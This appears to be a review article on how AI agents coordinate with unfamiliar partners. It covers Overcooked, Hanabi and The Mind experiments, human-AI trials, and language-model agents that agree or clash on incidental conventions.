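The table gives the average number of steps needed to finish on the largest boards, for agents trained with a standard method that does not learn a model of the environment.

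| Game | What the agent had to identify | Agent told the answer | RecBayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Strategy | 15.7 | 19.3 |
| Foraging | Directions | 33.7 | 66.5 |
| Predator-prey | Strategy | 31.8 | 32.7 |
| Predator-prey | Directions | 17.5 | 78.7 |

Having to identify the convention hurt performance much more than having to identify the strategy, even though the network recognised the convention sooner. This may be because a few early moves towards the wrong side are hard to undo, while one way of chasing prey can work with several strategies. But results varied widely between episodes, and a second version of RecBayes, which did learn a model of the environment, showed the same pattern only in the predator-prey game.

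Ribeiro and colleagues regard most of their results as near-optimal because they score each agent on a scale from random play to the original teammate. Random play took 458 steps in the last case, so an agent that takes 78.7 steps scores 0.85 out of 1. They did not test an agent that saw its teammates' actions, so the extra steps reflect the whole task of identifying teammates with a limited view. They also used only teams that RecBayes had trained with, so the results don't show how it would respond to an unfamiliar team.

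### Learned descriptions and harmless quirks

A fixed list of types can't cover every teammate. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) describes a shift from Bayesian updates over such lists to neural networks, called encoders, that learn to represent a teammate. An encoder turns the history of play into a series of numbers called an embedding. Two teammates can then have different embeddings even if neither matches a type on a fixed list.

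*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) introduced a method of this kind called POAM. The designer controls several members of a team, and their number can vary. The controlled agents share one policy network, but each has its own embedding of the team it is playing with. According to *Shapley Machine* (2025), a recurrent encoder computes this embedding from the agent's own observations and actions. Two other networks use the embedding to predict what the other agents observe and do. The policy receives the embedding along with the agent's current observation.

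This training rewards the encoder for using anything that helps it predict teammates, whether or not it matters for cooperation. Suppose that every server in training rests on the left side of the kitchen and every ingredient cook rests on the right. The side doesn't matter for cooperation, but the encoder may rely on it because it is visible early and predicts much of what a teammate will do. The agent might then mistake a new server who rests on the right for an ingredient cook, even though it would have identified every training partner correctly from the same cue.

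Wang and colleagues tested several methods with Overcooked partners that were not in the training set. They created varied partners by training each with its own hidden rewards and penalties, such as a penalty for picking up dishes. They also trained an agent specifically for each test partner and expressed other agents' scores as a share of that agent's score. The table shows averages over five kitchens.

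| Method | What the agent uses | Share of the specialist's score |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-utility self-play | Memory of the current episode | 44% |
| The same with an encoder | An embedding of earlier episodes as well | 29% |
| PACE | An embedding also trained to identify the training partner | 24% |
| CooT | The last five episodes, without compressing them into an embedding | 57% |

Adding an encoder lowered the average. Wang and colleagues suggest that the encoder preserved every feature of past play equally, including those irrelevant to coordination, and gave misleading descriptions of unfamiliar partners. This explanation fits the worry about quirks, but they did not test it by changing a partner's irrelevant habits. PACE, which also learns to identify training partners, did better than the plain encoder in two kitchens and worse in three.

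CooT is a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. It receives the last five episodes with the current partner and learns to choose the action that a specialist would take. This training puts less pressure on it than on a purely predictive encoder to store a quirk that doesn't change the best response. It might still use a quirk to recognise a partner if the quirk was correlated with something important during training.

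CooT also differs from the other methods in architecture and training, so its higher average cannot be attributed to this difference in objective alone. With unfamiliar partners, it still fell 43% short of the specialists on average. It reached 96% of the specialist's score in a kitchen where the cooks work in separate zones, but only 30% in Counter Circuit. In Coordination Ring it did no better than hidden-utility self-play.

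Wang and colleagues then varied CooT's training in Coordination Ring:

- **Fewer partners.** The score fell from 38.3 to 29.1 when they trained it with 12 partners instead of 36. With fewer partners, an accidental link between a habit and a role is more likely to hold for all of them, but the agent also sees fewer strategies.
- **Shuffled histories.** The score was 29.4 when they shuffled the individual steps of past episodes, compared with 37.5 without shuffling. Shuffling blocks of 20 steps did no harm. CooT therefore seems to need the order of events over short periods, such as a partner fetching a dish just before the soup is ready.
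- **Longer histories.** The score rose from 33.9 with one past episode to 41.1 with five, but was only 36.0 with seven. The researchers think that old episodes can mislead the agent because its partner's behaviour changes as the agent adapts.

CooT also faced changes of partner without warning. One partner had learned to keep moving, another to stand still and a third to avoid picking up dishes. CooT took between one and six episodes to reach its usual score with the new partner. The slowest recoveries took about as long as the old partner's episodes take to drop out of the five-episode history, so they are weak evidence that CooT noticed the change rather than just losing the outdated examples. The quicker recoveries may mean that it did notice, or that similar play suited both partners.

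### What a teammate is able to do

A cook who never picks up an onion may dislike the job, be leaving it to a partner, or be unable to do it. An agent that can tell which is true can use that knowledge in a different kitchen. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) therefore describes a partner by a list of abilities, each present or absent, and assumes that the list stays the same from task to task.

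The agent samples 500 possible lists of abilities after each task. For each list, it plans how a team with those abilities would have done the task, and keeps the list if the plan resembles what happened. If 80% of the kept lists include the ability to chop, it gives that ability a probability of 0.8. This resembles a Bayesian update, except that the agent simulates behaviour instead of looking up how probable that behaviour is. The agent needs no training partners, so it can't mistake their habits for signs of ability.

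The method worked well in a simulated household where one way of dividing the work was clearly better than the others. After five tasks, the agent's error in estimating its partner's 20 abilities was close to zero. In a version of Overcooked with 10 abilities, it still got about a fifth of them wrong. It assigned fewer impossible actions to its partner, but for two of the three kinds of partner, its plans conflicted with the partner's about as often as before. Tisnikar and colleagues point out that abilities limit what a partner can do but do not determine which of several good plans it will choose.

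This also makes missing actions hard to interpret. If the agent's planner would have sent a capable cook for onions, a partner who fetches dishes instead may appear unable to handle onions. The researchers encountered this problem with 225 recorded games of people playing under imposed restrictions. People rarely acted as the planner would have, so the agent rejected nearly every list, including correct ones.

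They then had the agent generate up to 50 different plans for each list and keep the list if any plan matched. The share of abilities it got wrong fell from 46–75% to 27–39%, depending on the restriction. But assuming that everyone could do everything would have done about as well in at least two of the three cases. For example, a player who could not handle any of the three vegetables lacked only 3 of the 10 abilities, so that assumption would have been wrong about 30% of them, compared with 29% for the method.

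### Where an unseen teammate is

When a teammate walks out of view, an agent has to rely on what it saw before. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents PIP, an agent built for this situation. Its belief module predicts roughly where the partner is now and will be over the next 20 steps, and which actions the partner will take soon and in the longer run. The module learns from the partner's true positions and actions during training, but during play it has only the agent's own observations.

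PIP also trains with artificial partners from a generator. To make these partners more varied, the researchers trained an encoder on the combined views of both agents, then trained a second encoder to produce similar embeddings from one agent's view. They tested each component in an open kitchen with 12 partners not used in PIP's training.

| Partner generator | Predicts actions | Predicts location | Score |
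|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | No | 163 |
| Improved | No | No | 182 |
| Improved | Yes | No | 211 |
| Improved | No | Yes | 213 |
| Standard | Yes | Yes | 183 |
| Improved | Yes | Yes | 249 |

The predictions helped more with the improved generator, which fits the idea that an agent needs varied partners to learn which cues are reliable. But prediction did not always help. The standard agent's score fell from 163 to 89 when the researchers trained its main network to predict the partner's location and current action as well. PIP keeps its predictions in a separate module, though it also predicts somewhat different things.

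Yang and colleagues showed that PIP uses its belief module by setting the module's output to zero while leaving the agent's observations and memory unchanged. This had little effect on the agent's actions while the partner was in view. The effect grew after the partner disappeared, then shrank again after a long absence. The score fell most with the partners that were out of view most often. If zeroing the output had merely disrupted the network, the agent's actions should also have changed while the partner was visible.

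Limited vision made little difference to PIP's score in the open kitchen. A version trained and tested with a full view scored 256, 7 points higher, a difference well within the uncertainty. But partners were hidden less often there than in the other kitchens. Yang and colleagues do not compare these scores to those PIP achieved with its training partners, so the results do not show how much worse it does with strangers.

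The researchers also removed orientation from the belief module's input, describing it as a shortcut, so that the module would have to learn from the rest of the history. But cooks in this kitchen must face what they use, so orientation is one of the cues most likely to mean the same thing when the partner is a stranger. The policy still received orientation as input.

The mask may prepare the module for times when the partner is out of view and its orientation is unknown. It may also discard the best clue to where the partner was heading when it disappeared. The ablations do not vary the mask, so they do not show whether it has either effect. Researchers could train the module with and without orientation and compare its predictions just after an unfamiliar partner leaves the agent's view.

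## What changes when the partner is a person?

In a game, a person gives cues that a trained partner lacks. People look at things before they reach for them, and they hesitate when they are unsure. They also learn the agent's habits as they play, so their behaviour can change during a session.

Most benchmarks hide gaze and hesitation from the agent. A Hanabi agent receives its partner's moves but not how long each one took, and *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) prohibits body language as well as speech and text. In Overcooked, whether the agent can detect hesitation depends on how the game handles time. Some studies run the game at five steps per second, so a person who stops to think appears as a cook standing still. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) uses a version that waits until every player has chosen a move, so a quick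 decision looks the same as a slow one. Some teams in that study had two people and one machine. The researchers did not allow the people to talk but did not control nonverbal cues, so the two people may have exchanged information that the machine could not receive.

The evidence on gaze comes from experiments with robots. *Design and Implementation of a Human-Robot Joint Action Framework using Augmented Reality* (2022) describes work by Huang and colleagues, whose model predicted people's requests from their eye movements alone with 76% accuracy. A robot that acted on such predictions reached the right object 2.5 seconds earlier than one that only reacted, and people viewed it more positively. *Gaze Detection and Analysis for Initiating Joint Activity in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) describes an experiment in which a particular sequence of glances triggered a robot's behaviour.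 This helped people finish their task even though they did not know what the robot was responding to, so they can't have been signalling on purpose. Tracking the eyes also led to more efficient interaction than tracking the head, although head direction is closer to the facing direction that a cook shows in Overcooked.

People may also benefit from watching a partner's work in progress. In *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had 25 pairs reproduce a route on a map, with one person guiding and the other drawing. Afterwards, participants labelled what they had believed their partner was thinking at each of 2,987 actions. In about half the sessions, the guide could watch the drawing in progress. In the larger set of sessions, participants labelled their partner as understanding and aligned for an average of 66% of actions when the guide could see the drawing and 49% when it was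 hidden. In a smaller set reserved for testing models, the figures were 71% and 60%. Sessions varied widely, so these results are only suggestive.

### Reading a partner's silence

The clearest experiment on timing uses the card game *The Mind*. At level $n$, two players each receive $n$ cards from a deck numbered 1 to 100. Together they must play all their cards in ascending order, without taking turns or communicating. The only clue to a partner's next card is how long the partner waits. For *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026) recruited 150 people and paired each with one of five programmed partners.

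The simplest strategy is to wait in proportion to the gap between one's lowest card and the last card played. At half a second per number, a player who holds the 20 at the start waits 10 seconds. This works perfectly if both players keep the same tempo, but it ignores what the partner's silence reveals. A Bayesian player uses the silence as evidence:

$$P(B=k\mid T_B>t)\;\propto\;P(T_B>t\mid B=k)\,P(B=k)$$

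Here $B$ is the partner's lowest card and $T_B$ is the time at which the partner will play it. A partner with a very low card would probably have played already, so low values of $B$ become less likely with every second of silence. The Bayesian partners in the study played once they were 85% sure that their own card was the lower one. With the study's settings, a Bayesian player who holds the 20 at the first level should play after about 2 seconds, because most of the cards the partner could hold are higher and a short silence rules out many of the rest. With the 60, that player waits about 34 seconds, slightly longer than the 30 seconds of the simple strategy.

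Two of the partners also adjusted their tempo to the person's. If such a partner starts at 0.5 seconds per number and the person waits eight seconds after the 20 before playing the 30, the person's implied tempo is 0.8 seconds per number. The partner then moves 30% of the way towards that tempo, to 0.59.

Yang and colleagues found that the Bayesian strategy described people's play best, though people may not have calculated any probabilities. People also adapted to their partner during the game, while none of the AI models in the study seemed to do so efficiently.

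The task determines part of what a silence means, because playing in ascending order requires holding high cards for longer. But the rules don't set the tempo, and one second per number would work as well as half a second if both players kept to it. A newcomer can therefore tell at once that a long wait suggests a high card, but has to learn the partner's tempo to estimate how high the card is.

### Hints from partners that consider intent

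In Hanabi, people's success depends heavily on how their partner chooses its hints. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,040 games that Eger and colleagues had recorded for a 2017 study, in which 228 people played with three programmed agents, assigned at random for each game. Outer looks for a playable card in the person's hand and names its colour or rank at random. Intentional predicts how the person will react to each hint and avoids hints that would prompt a bad play. Full chooses hints in the same way and also treats the hints it receives as instructions.

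The table covers the 15,472 cards that people played.

| Partner | Literal risk of the cards people played | Actual failures | Convention gap (percentage points) | Hinted cards that were playable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 | 57.4% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 | 59.3% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 | 43.5% |

People took similar literal risks with Full, Intentional and Outer, but failed about twice as often with Outer. Differences in skill don't explain this, because among people who played with both Outer and one of the other two, the gap between literal risk and actual failure rate was still 16 to 19 percentage points smaller with Outer. Two people made 53% of the plays, but the pattern remained when Fukushima and colleagues gave every participant equal weight.

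Outer's hints gave people slightly more literal information than the other agents' hints, ruling out more possibilities across the whole hand (39% against about 36%). But when people responded to a hint by playing a card, the play failed 31% of the time after a hint from Outer and about 8% of the time after a hint from either of the others. People may have interpreted all three partners' hints as purposeful, which helped only when they were. The agents also differ in other ways, so showing that Intentional's predictions about the person caused the difference in failure rates would require testing a version of Intentional without them.

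The timing of hints, measured in turns, also helped to predict which card people played. Fukushima and colleagues fitted a model that gives each card in a hand a probability of being played. When the model used only literal risk, it gave the card people chose a typical (geometric mean) probability of 38% in games with AI partners. Adding when each card had last received a hint raised this to 56%. In human pairs, the figure rose from 50% to 62%. People favoured recently hinted cards but did not always play the most recently hinted one. With Full, always playing that card would have failed 17.2% of the time, compared with 14.4% for the cards people chose.

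The absence of a hint did not help people who played with these agents. When they played a card that no hint had touched, 84.3% of the 778 plays failed, although the literal calculation predicted 72.2%. Experienced human pairs fail at such plays far less often than predicted. A player who expects a finesse or a timely warning will make mistakes with a partner that gives neither. But some of the plays may have been guesses, and the players may not have known these conventions.

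Full's own plays are evidence that it read people's intentions. Based only on the literal content of the hints, its plays had a 32.3% risk of failing, but 15.4% failed, so Full apparently learned more from people's choice of hints than from their literal content alone. Even so, teams with Intentional, which almost never took a literal risk, had the highest average score, 12.1 points under the published rules.

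### Trained agents in trials with people

Carroll and colleagues (2019) found that Overcooked agents trained by self-play did poorly with people. Agents trained with a model that imitated recorded human play did better with them. In the paper's example of one way a human-agent team can fail, the person and the agent both go for a dish.

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* tested whether agents trained without human recordings could do as well. The researchers recruited 114 people online, and each played 20 one-minute games with varying agents and kitchens. After every two games, they compared their last two partners. Agents trained by fictitious co-play scored higher on average than those trained by self-play, in a jointly trained population, or with a human imitator, and participants preferred them to all three. Removing the less skilled partners from fictitious co-play training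 significantly lowered the agents' scores with people.

The recordings suggest why. People moved rarely, and agents trained only with skilled copies of themselves are not used to such partners. Agents trained by fictitious co-play moved more than the others in four of the five kitchens. One participant wrote that some partners seemed to know they had to go around, while others got "stuck" until the person moved. Going around someone requires responding to their position. The agents from fictitious co-play also used both pots almost equally, as people did, whereas the other agents strongly preferred one. That could make an agent a better partner even if it doesn't read intentions, because it has no preferred pot to compete for.

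People may prefer one agent to another even when they score about the same with both. Human teams delivered about as many soups with the imitator-trained agent as with the population-trained agent, but people preferred the imitator-trained one. Fukushima and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2021 study of Hanabi by Siu and colleagues, in which people preferred rule-based agents to agents trained by reinforcement learning despite similar scores. They also cite a 2019 study by Liang and colleagues, in which 41% of participants thought an agent was human if it considered what its hints would imply, compared with 24% for a baseline agent.

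*Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette et al., 2025) aimed to make agents easier for people to follow. It split each agent into a "manager" that picks one of 12 subtasks, such as fetching a dish, and a "worker" that learns to carry it out. In trials with 71 people, the split agents scored higher than undivided agents trained with the same kinds of partner, and people rated them as more understandable and cooperative.

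The researchers' suggested explanation is that an undivided agent can learn to hold on to an onion until its teammate stands in a particular place and faces a particular way. The worker has no reason to learn this, because its reward does not depend on what the teammate does. If they are right, an agent could rely on which way a new teammate faces even when that reveals nothing useful about the teammate's plans. They did not test this, but others could look for moments when an undivided agent stalls while working with a person, then change only the direction the person's cook appears to face.

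In Sheng and Paleja's 2026 trial, ten people each played with a machine partner, and another 20 formed ten teams of two people and a machine. The trial tested a new method that trains agents to steer the team towards patterns of play that worked well in simulation. The method identifies these patterns from recent positions, facing directions, held objects and actions. Its clearest gains over two strong alternatives came in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. In one of these, a two-player kitchen that required a long chain of steps, teams averaged 251 points, compared with 217 and 174 for the alternatives. Participants still trusted human teammates more than the machines. The trial does not show which of the recorded features the agent needed.

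### Do good scores mean that an agent reads its partner?

A person can rescue an inattentive agent by working around it, so a good team score does not prove that the agent was paying attention. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, therefore count how often one player's action makes another player's action possible. If $\text{add}(a)$ is the set of facts that an action makes true and $\text{pre}(a)$ is the set of facts it requires, two players' actions are interdependent when

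$$\text{add}(a_j^{t})\subseteq\text{pre}(a_i^{t+k})$$

For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. The researchers call such interdependence constructive if the object contributes to the goal and isn't just passed back and forth.

The study paired 36 people, five of them in a pilot, with agents trained by four methods that prepare an agent for many partners. In Counter Circuit, where passing onions is faster but optional, the agents mostly didn't pick up the objects that people put down for them. The table also gives the agents' scores with a human proxy, a model trained to imitate people.

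| Training method | Score with the proxy | Score with people | People's offers that the agent ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 100 | 76 | 70% |
| Maximum entropy training | 140 | 50 | 82% |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 160 | 41 | 81% |
| Fictitious co-play | 100 | 23 | 98% |

The correlation between score and constructive interdependence was only 0.19 in this kitchen. When the agents played with copies of themselves, COLE and hidden-utility self-play both scored 120, but COLE's team averaged 10.2 constructive interdependences and the hidden-utility team averaged 1.8. When a programmed partner consistently passed onions, COLE ignored 89% of its offers, and the agents from fictitious co-play and hidden-utility self-play ignored all of them.

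In Forced Coordination, the agents ignored only 37–41% of people's offers, and the correlation was 0.81. But the correlation is little evidence that the agents read their partners, because every soup there requires three onions and a dish from the other side of the counter, so a team needs four transfers for every 20 points. COLE's teams with people averaged 57 points and 11.4 constructive interdependences, which is almost exactly that ratio.

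The lower rate of ignored offers in Forced Coordination fits the idea that agents handle cues better when the task enforces their meaning. The task does this for an onion on the counter in Forced Coordination, but not in Counter Circuit. However, the agents may not be interpreting their partner in either kitchen. In Forced Coordination, an agent that needs an onion can only get one from the counter. In Counter Circuit, some of the "offers" may have been onions that people put down to free their hands, since the measure classifies actions by what they make possible, not by what the person intended.

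The interdependence measure can also miss attentive behaviour. An agent that sees a person coming and steps out of the way is responding to a cue, but the measure doesn't count this because no object is passed. Low interdependence is therefore good evidence that an agent did not adopt the passing plan, but weaker evidence that it ignored its partner.

In preliminary experiments, Biswas and colleagues added constructive interdependence to the training reward. Agents then relied on each other more without losing much of their task score. Sheng and Paleja found that rewarding handovers directly could lead agents to pass objects back and forth without making progress. Biswas and colleagues' definition of constructive interdependence excludes such exchanges.

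### Can people read agents?

People can also struggle to tell what an agent is about to do. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* tested whether it helps to show people predictions of the agent's actions. The researchers trained a separate model to predict an agent's next three actions, and drew these on the screen as arrows and icons. They divided 87 people into three groups, which saw the model's predictions, random predictions or none. In each of five kitchens, each person played one 80-second game with a self-play agent and one with an agent trained by fictitious co-play.

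Seeing the model's predictions of the agent's next steps raised people's scores in four of the five kitchens, with both agents, and made them feel better able to anticipate their partner. Random predictions did not help, so the benefit did not come from simply having arrows on the screen. The predictions made no significant difference in the fifth kitchen, where the division of labour was obvious and the players rarely crossed paths.

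The model had no access to the agent's network and worked from the last ten steps of the game, so during a game it used only information that the person could also see. When the agent played with people, the model predicted between 60% and 87% of its actions correctly, depending on the agent and the kitchen. The agent's behaviour therefore contained usable cues that people were missing, perhaps because they were new to the agent, while the model had trained on the agent's past games.

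Some of these cues are hard to learn in a few minutes. In one recorded situation with two routes to the serving area, the agent trained with fictitious co-play took the upper route, while the self-play agent took the lower one even though the person was standing in it. The soup the agent was carrying made its destination obvious, but the arrows helped with the route, which depended on the agent's own habits.

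### What a human proxy keeps and loses

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often test agents with human proxies first. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* drew on five recorded 1,200-step games between people for each kitchen. It used half the data to build a training partner and the other half to build the proxy for testing. According to Fukushima and colleagues, Dizdarević and colleagues' 2025 Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2) supplies Hanabi proxies built from games on Hanab Live.

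A proxy can preserve broad features of human play. In the fictitious co-play study, the method outperformed the others with both the proxy and people, and in both cases it needed the less skilled training partners. The imitators also gave agents practice with a partner that rarely moves.

Other rankings of methods have been less consistent between proxies and people. In Biswas and colleagues' Counter Circuit results, hidden-utility self-play ranked first of four methods with the proxy and third with people, and every method scored lower with people. Inexperience may explain part of the drop, since 23 of the 36 people were unfamiliar with the game. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues compiled published Overcooked scores and adjusted them to the same game length. Fictitious co-play averaged 157 with a proxy and 119 with people, while PECAN, another method, averaged 105 with a proxy and 134 with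 people. These figures come from different laboratories with different proxies and participants, so the proxies may not be the only cause of the reversal.

Imitators of human players lose some of the cues that agents might use. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues trained their imitators, they deleted every step in which both players stood still, because this improved performance. An agent trained or tested with such an imitator therefore gets a distorted picture of how people hesitate together. In Hanabi, Fukushima and Puphal's imitator kept the habit of playing a card after a colour hint but lost the finesse. Such imitators also do not keep learning from one game to the next, whereas a person can get used to an agent that always takes the upper route.

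A proxy's score is a poor guide to whether it gives the same cues as people. Researchers could compare the cues directly by measuring, in matching situations, how often people and the proxy turn early, pause or leave an onion on the counter, and what they do next.

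## Do language-model agents coordinate on incidental cues too?

A language model learns about a game from a written description, which includes details that don't affect the rules, such as the names of the actions, their order and the language of the instructions. Any of these can become a cue to what a partner will choose. People use such details too. Two strangers who have to choose the same lever may both pick the only red one because it stands out. Economists call such a choice a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), which compares more than 20 models with people, warns that a model and a person may fail to coordinate if different things stand out to them.

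Hayler and colleagues used nine small games to test whether independently developed models agree on such cues. In two games, the players have to decide who goes first through a narrow tunnel or across a fragile bridge. In five others, including Cat and Dog and two versions of a similar game with ten rounds, one player has to pass on hidden information. In the remaining two, both players choose at the same time and score if their choices fit together.

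Models played as text agents, which read what has happened so far and pick the next action, and as code agents, which write a program for both roles before the game starts. Both had instructions to aim for good results with independently developed partners. But text agents based on GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed to coordinate in seven of the nine games, although each played with a copy of itself.

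### Opposite codes that both seem natural

In one round of Cat and Dog, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code for the light, but chose "on" for the cat because an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 called the opposite code natural, since a light could warn of a dog. Removing the wall would have earned them a safe 5 points.

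Some models did not have a consistent code. Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same situation 100 times and found that Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on for both animals, so Bob learned nothing from it. Perhaps "on" seemed the natural signal for whichever animal the model was told about. Self-play would tend to remove this mistake.

A model with a stable idea of what was natural could use it to coordinate with a copy of itself, so the researchers told the models that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals.

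Code agents wrote programs that worked well with themselves, but often not with others. The table gives average scores in Cat and Dog.

| Model | Program paired with itself | With a program from another run of the same model | With programs from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |
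| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |

The middle column is based on only three pairs of programs per model, so the exact figures mean little. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini each seem to have chosen the same code from run to run, whereas separate self-play runs in Cat and Dog produced opposite codes about half the time. Pairing only programs from the same model would not have revealed the problem with GPT-5.2 and Gemini.

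The two kinds of failure look alike, but the codes have different origins. In self-play, an accidental habit gains meaning because reward strengthens it. The language models had no shared history of play, so their codes probably come from associations in their training text and from the wording of the task. Hayler and colleagues did not trace any code to particular training texts.

### Changing only the words

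Hayler and colleagues tested whether wording matters by changing it while keeping the payoffs the same. In one version of Cat and Dog, Alice chose between a red light and a blue light instead of "on" and "off". GPT models removed the wall more often in this version, while two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed it less often. When the researchers translated the instructions into German, Qwen3-14B became more likely to end the game for 1 point.

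Code agents often matched the first animal with the first state of the light. Some put "on" first, but others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which reversed the code. Two agents that both used alphabetical order could also disagree if their instructions were in different languages, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

### When a label helps

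A label can also make coordination easier. In the card game Tiny Hanabi, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and plays A, B or C. The second player sees this action and responds. Playing B guarantees 8 points if the partner responds sensibly, but first players who use A and C to signal which card they hold can earn 10.

In a version where either code works equally well, programs from different models averaged 9.5 points together, because most of them matched A with 1 and C with 2. A method that ignored the labels would have earned 8. In the original version, only the opposite code, A for 2 and C for 1, can always earn 10. Some programs chose that code based on the payoffs, while others stuck to alphabetical order, and programs from different models averaged only 6.5.

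The Semantic Selection game tests whether agents follow the highest payoff or an incidental cue. One lever pays 1.01, the highest reward, while another is marked with a big red arrow. Either lever is a good choice, but only if both players choose it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the highest reward, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. If half of all agents followed the arrow and half followed the payoff, two randomly paired agents would match only half the time.

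Models did better in a game where players can work out the cue's meaning from the task itself. Bob has a lever that releases either a trampoline or a tiger, and only Alice can see which. If she jumps, Bob can infer it is the trampoline, because she would have no reason to jump towards a tiger. Code agents based on several models found this solution. Two standard reinforcement learning methods usually settle on never jumping and never pulling the lever, since neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

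### Do more capable models do better?

Longer reasoning did not reliably help in Cat and Dog. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 with low reasoning effort to 0.9 with high effort, as it became more likely to assume that a shared convention existed. Grok 4.1 Fast also scored lower with more effort, but the differences were within the uncertainty.

The results for newer models were mixed. As Alice, Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low effort but removed it 74% of the time at high effort. Grok 4.5's rate rose from 26% to 49%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose only from 6% to 11%, far below that of the older GPT-5.2. The small Qwen3-14B almost always removed the wall, unlike the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

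*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* reports better results for the latest models. Its Grounded Coordination kitchens pose a problem similar to Cat and Dog, which the paper does not include. In the simple version, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 138 points when paired with themselves and 137 with programs from other runs. For GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, the averages were 116 and 82. Programs by different models also worked well together, especially those by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

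These agents had up to two hours to test and revise their programs, whereas Hayler and colleagues' code agents had a single attempt. Revising programs after feedback raised scores with other runs in all 30 comparisons. But GPT-6 Astra beat the strongest reinforcement learning method in nine of ten environments even with a single attempt, so the models have also improved.

Prior knowledge of the kitchens probably does not explain this. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six, and it also did well in two kitchens designed for the study. In one of those two, its programs averaged 77 points when paired with programs from other runs, compared with 36 for ordinary self-play agents.

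More capable models can also develop more specialised codes. When told to maximise their score in self-play, the more capable models had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. The same models coordinated better across runs when told to prepare for independent partners.

### Agreeing on principles in advance

Developers who cannot agree on a code might still agree on how their agents should choose one. Hayler and colleagues propose a coordination-friendly definition, a short set of principles that every developer adds to their agent's instructions. Their handwritten version tells an agent to avoid a signal if a different one would have worked equally well, and to avoid assigning roles that could just as easily be reversed. This is similar to other-play, but the agent has to recognise the symmetry itself.

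With these principles, every pair of text agents tested in Cat and Dog earned the safe 5 points. Programs from different models improved their average score from −0.5 to 4.5. Giving text agents examples of good coordination from three other games was less reliable, and some pairs still lost points on average. The success in Cat and Dog is unsurprising because the handwritten principles nearly describe the problem with the light.

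The principles worked less well in other games. Code agents improved little outside Cat and Dog and Semantic Selection. In a ten-round game where text agents could learn a code from experience, Grok 4.1 Fast's average fell from 96 to 50 because it chose the safe option every time. In the fragile bridge game, the principles stopped the bridge's damaging collapses, but the players often waited for each other, and the share of failed games rose from 14% to 30%.

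The researchers also had a language model revise the principles and keep versions that improved cross-play in two training games. The result was a one-sentence instruction to prefer actions that remain reasonable under several interpretations a partner might have. It improved Grok 4.1 Fast's play as a text agent more than the handwritten version did. Gains were modest for programs written by different models.

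### When agents can talk

Agents that can talk still face this problem, because their words can also rely on a convention. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on small mazes. Two agents each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents could talk freely but had to agree on every move. Most models could solve at least part of a maze alone, even when given the two incomplete maps, but nearly all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves.

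In one conversation, two copies of Grok 3 wrote coordinates in different orders. The first put the row first without saying so, and the second put the column first. The mistake was not immediately visible because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in both orders. Both orders are common in writing, and the agents had no shared history to settle which one they were using.

The agent that spoke first could prevent such mistakes. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 started and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini started. When o3 spoke first, it typically defined the coordinates and asked for the missing squares. When it spoke second, it tended to copy its partner's less precise style. A single opening message from o3 also helped two weaker models finish the task on their own.

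### Language models playing Hanabi

Hanabi limits what players can say, so conventions matter more. Hayler and colleagues describe a failure in a smaller version with three colours and three ranks. The yellow 1 was already on its stack, and GPT-5.2 held another yellow 1, which was useless, and a red 1 it could play. Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to point out the red card, but the hint applied to both cards. Because the hint came after the first yellow 1 had been played, GPT-5.2 inferred that both cards were playable. It played the older one, the yellow 1, and lost the team's only life. GPT-5.2 was following a common human convention that players hint only useful cards, but Gemini was not.

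In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in full games with two to five players. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 out of 25 points. The amount of help in the prompt affected how the models played as well as how they scored. With a minimal prompt, o4-mini discarded only when the team had no hints left, but it discarded more often when the prompt included strategy advice and a list of possible cards. A discard by the same model could therefore mean different things depending on its prompt, which a partner might not see.

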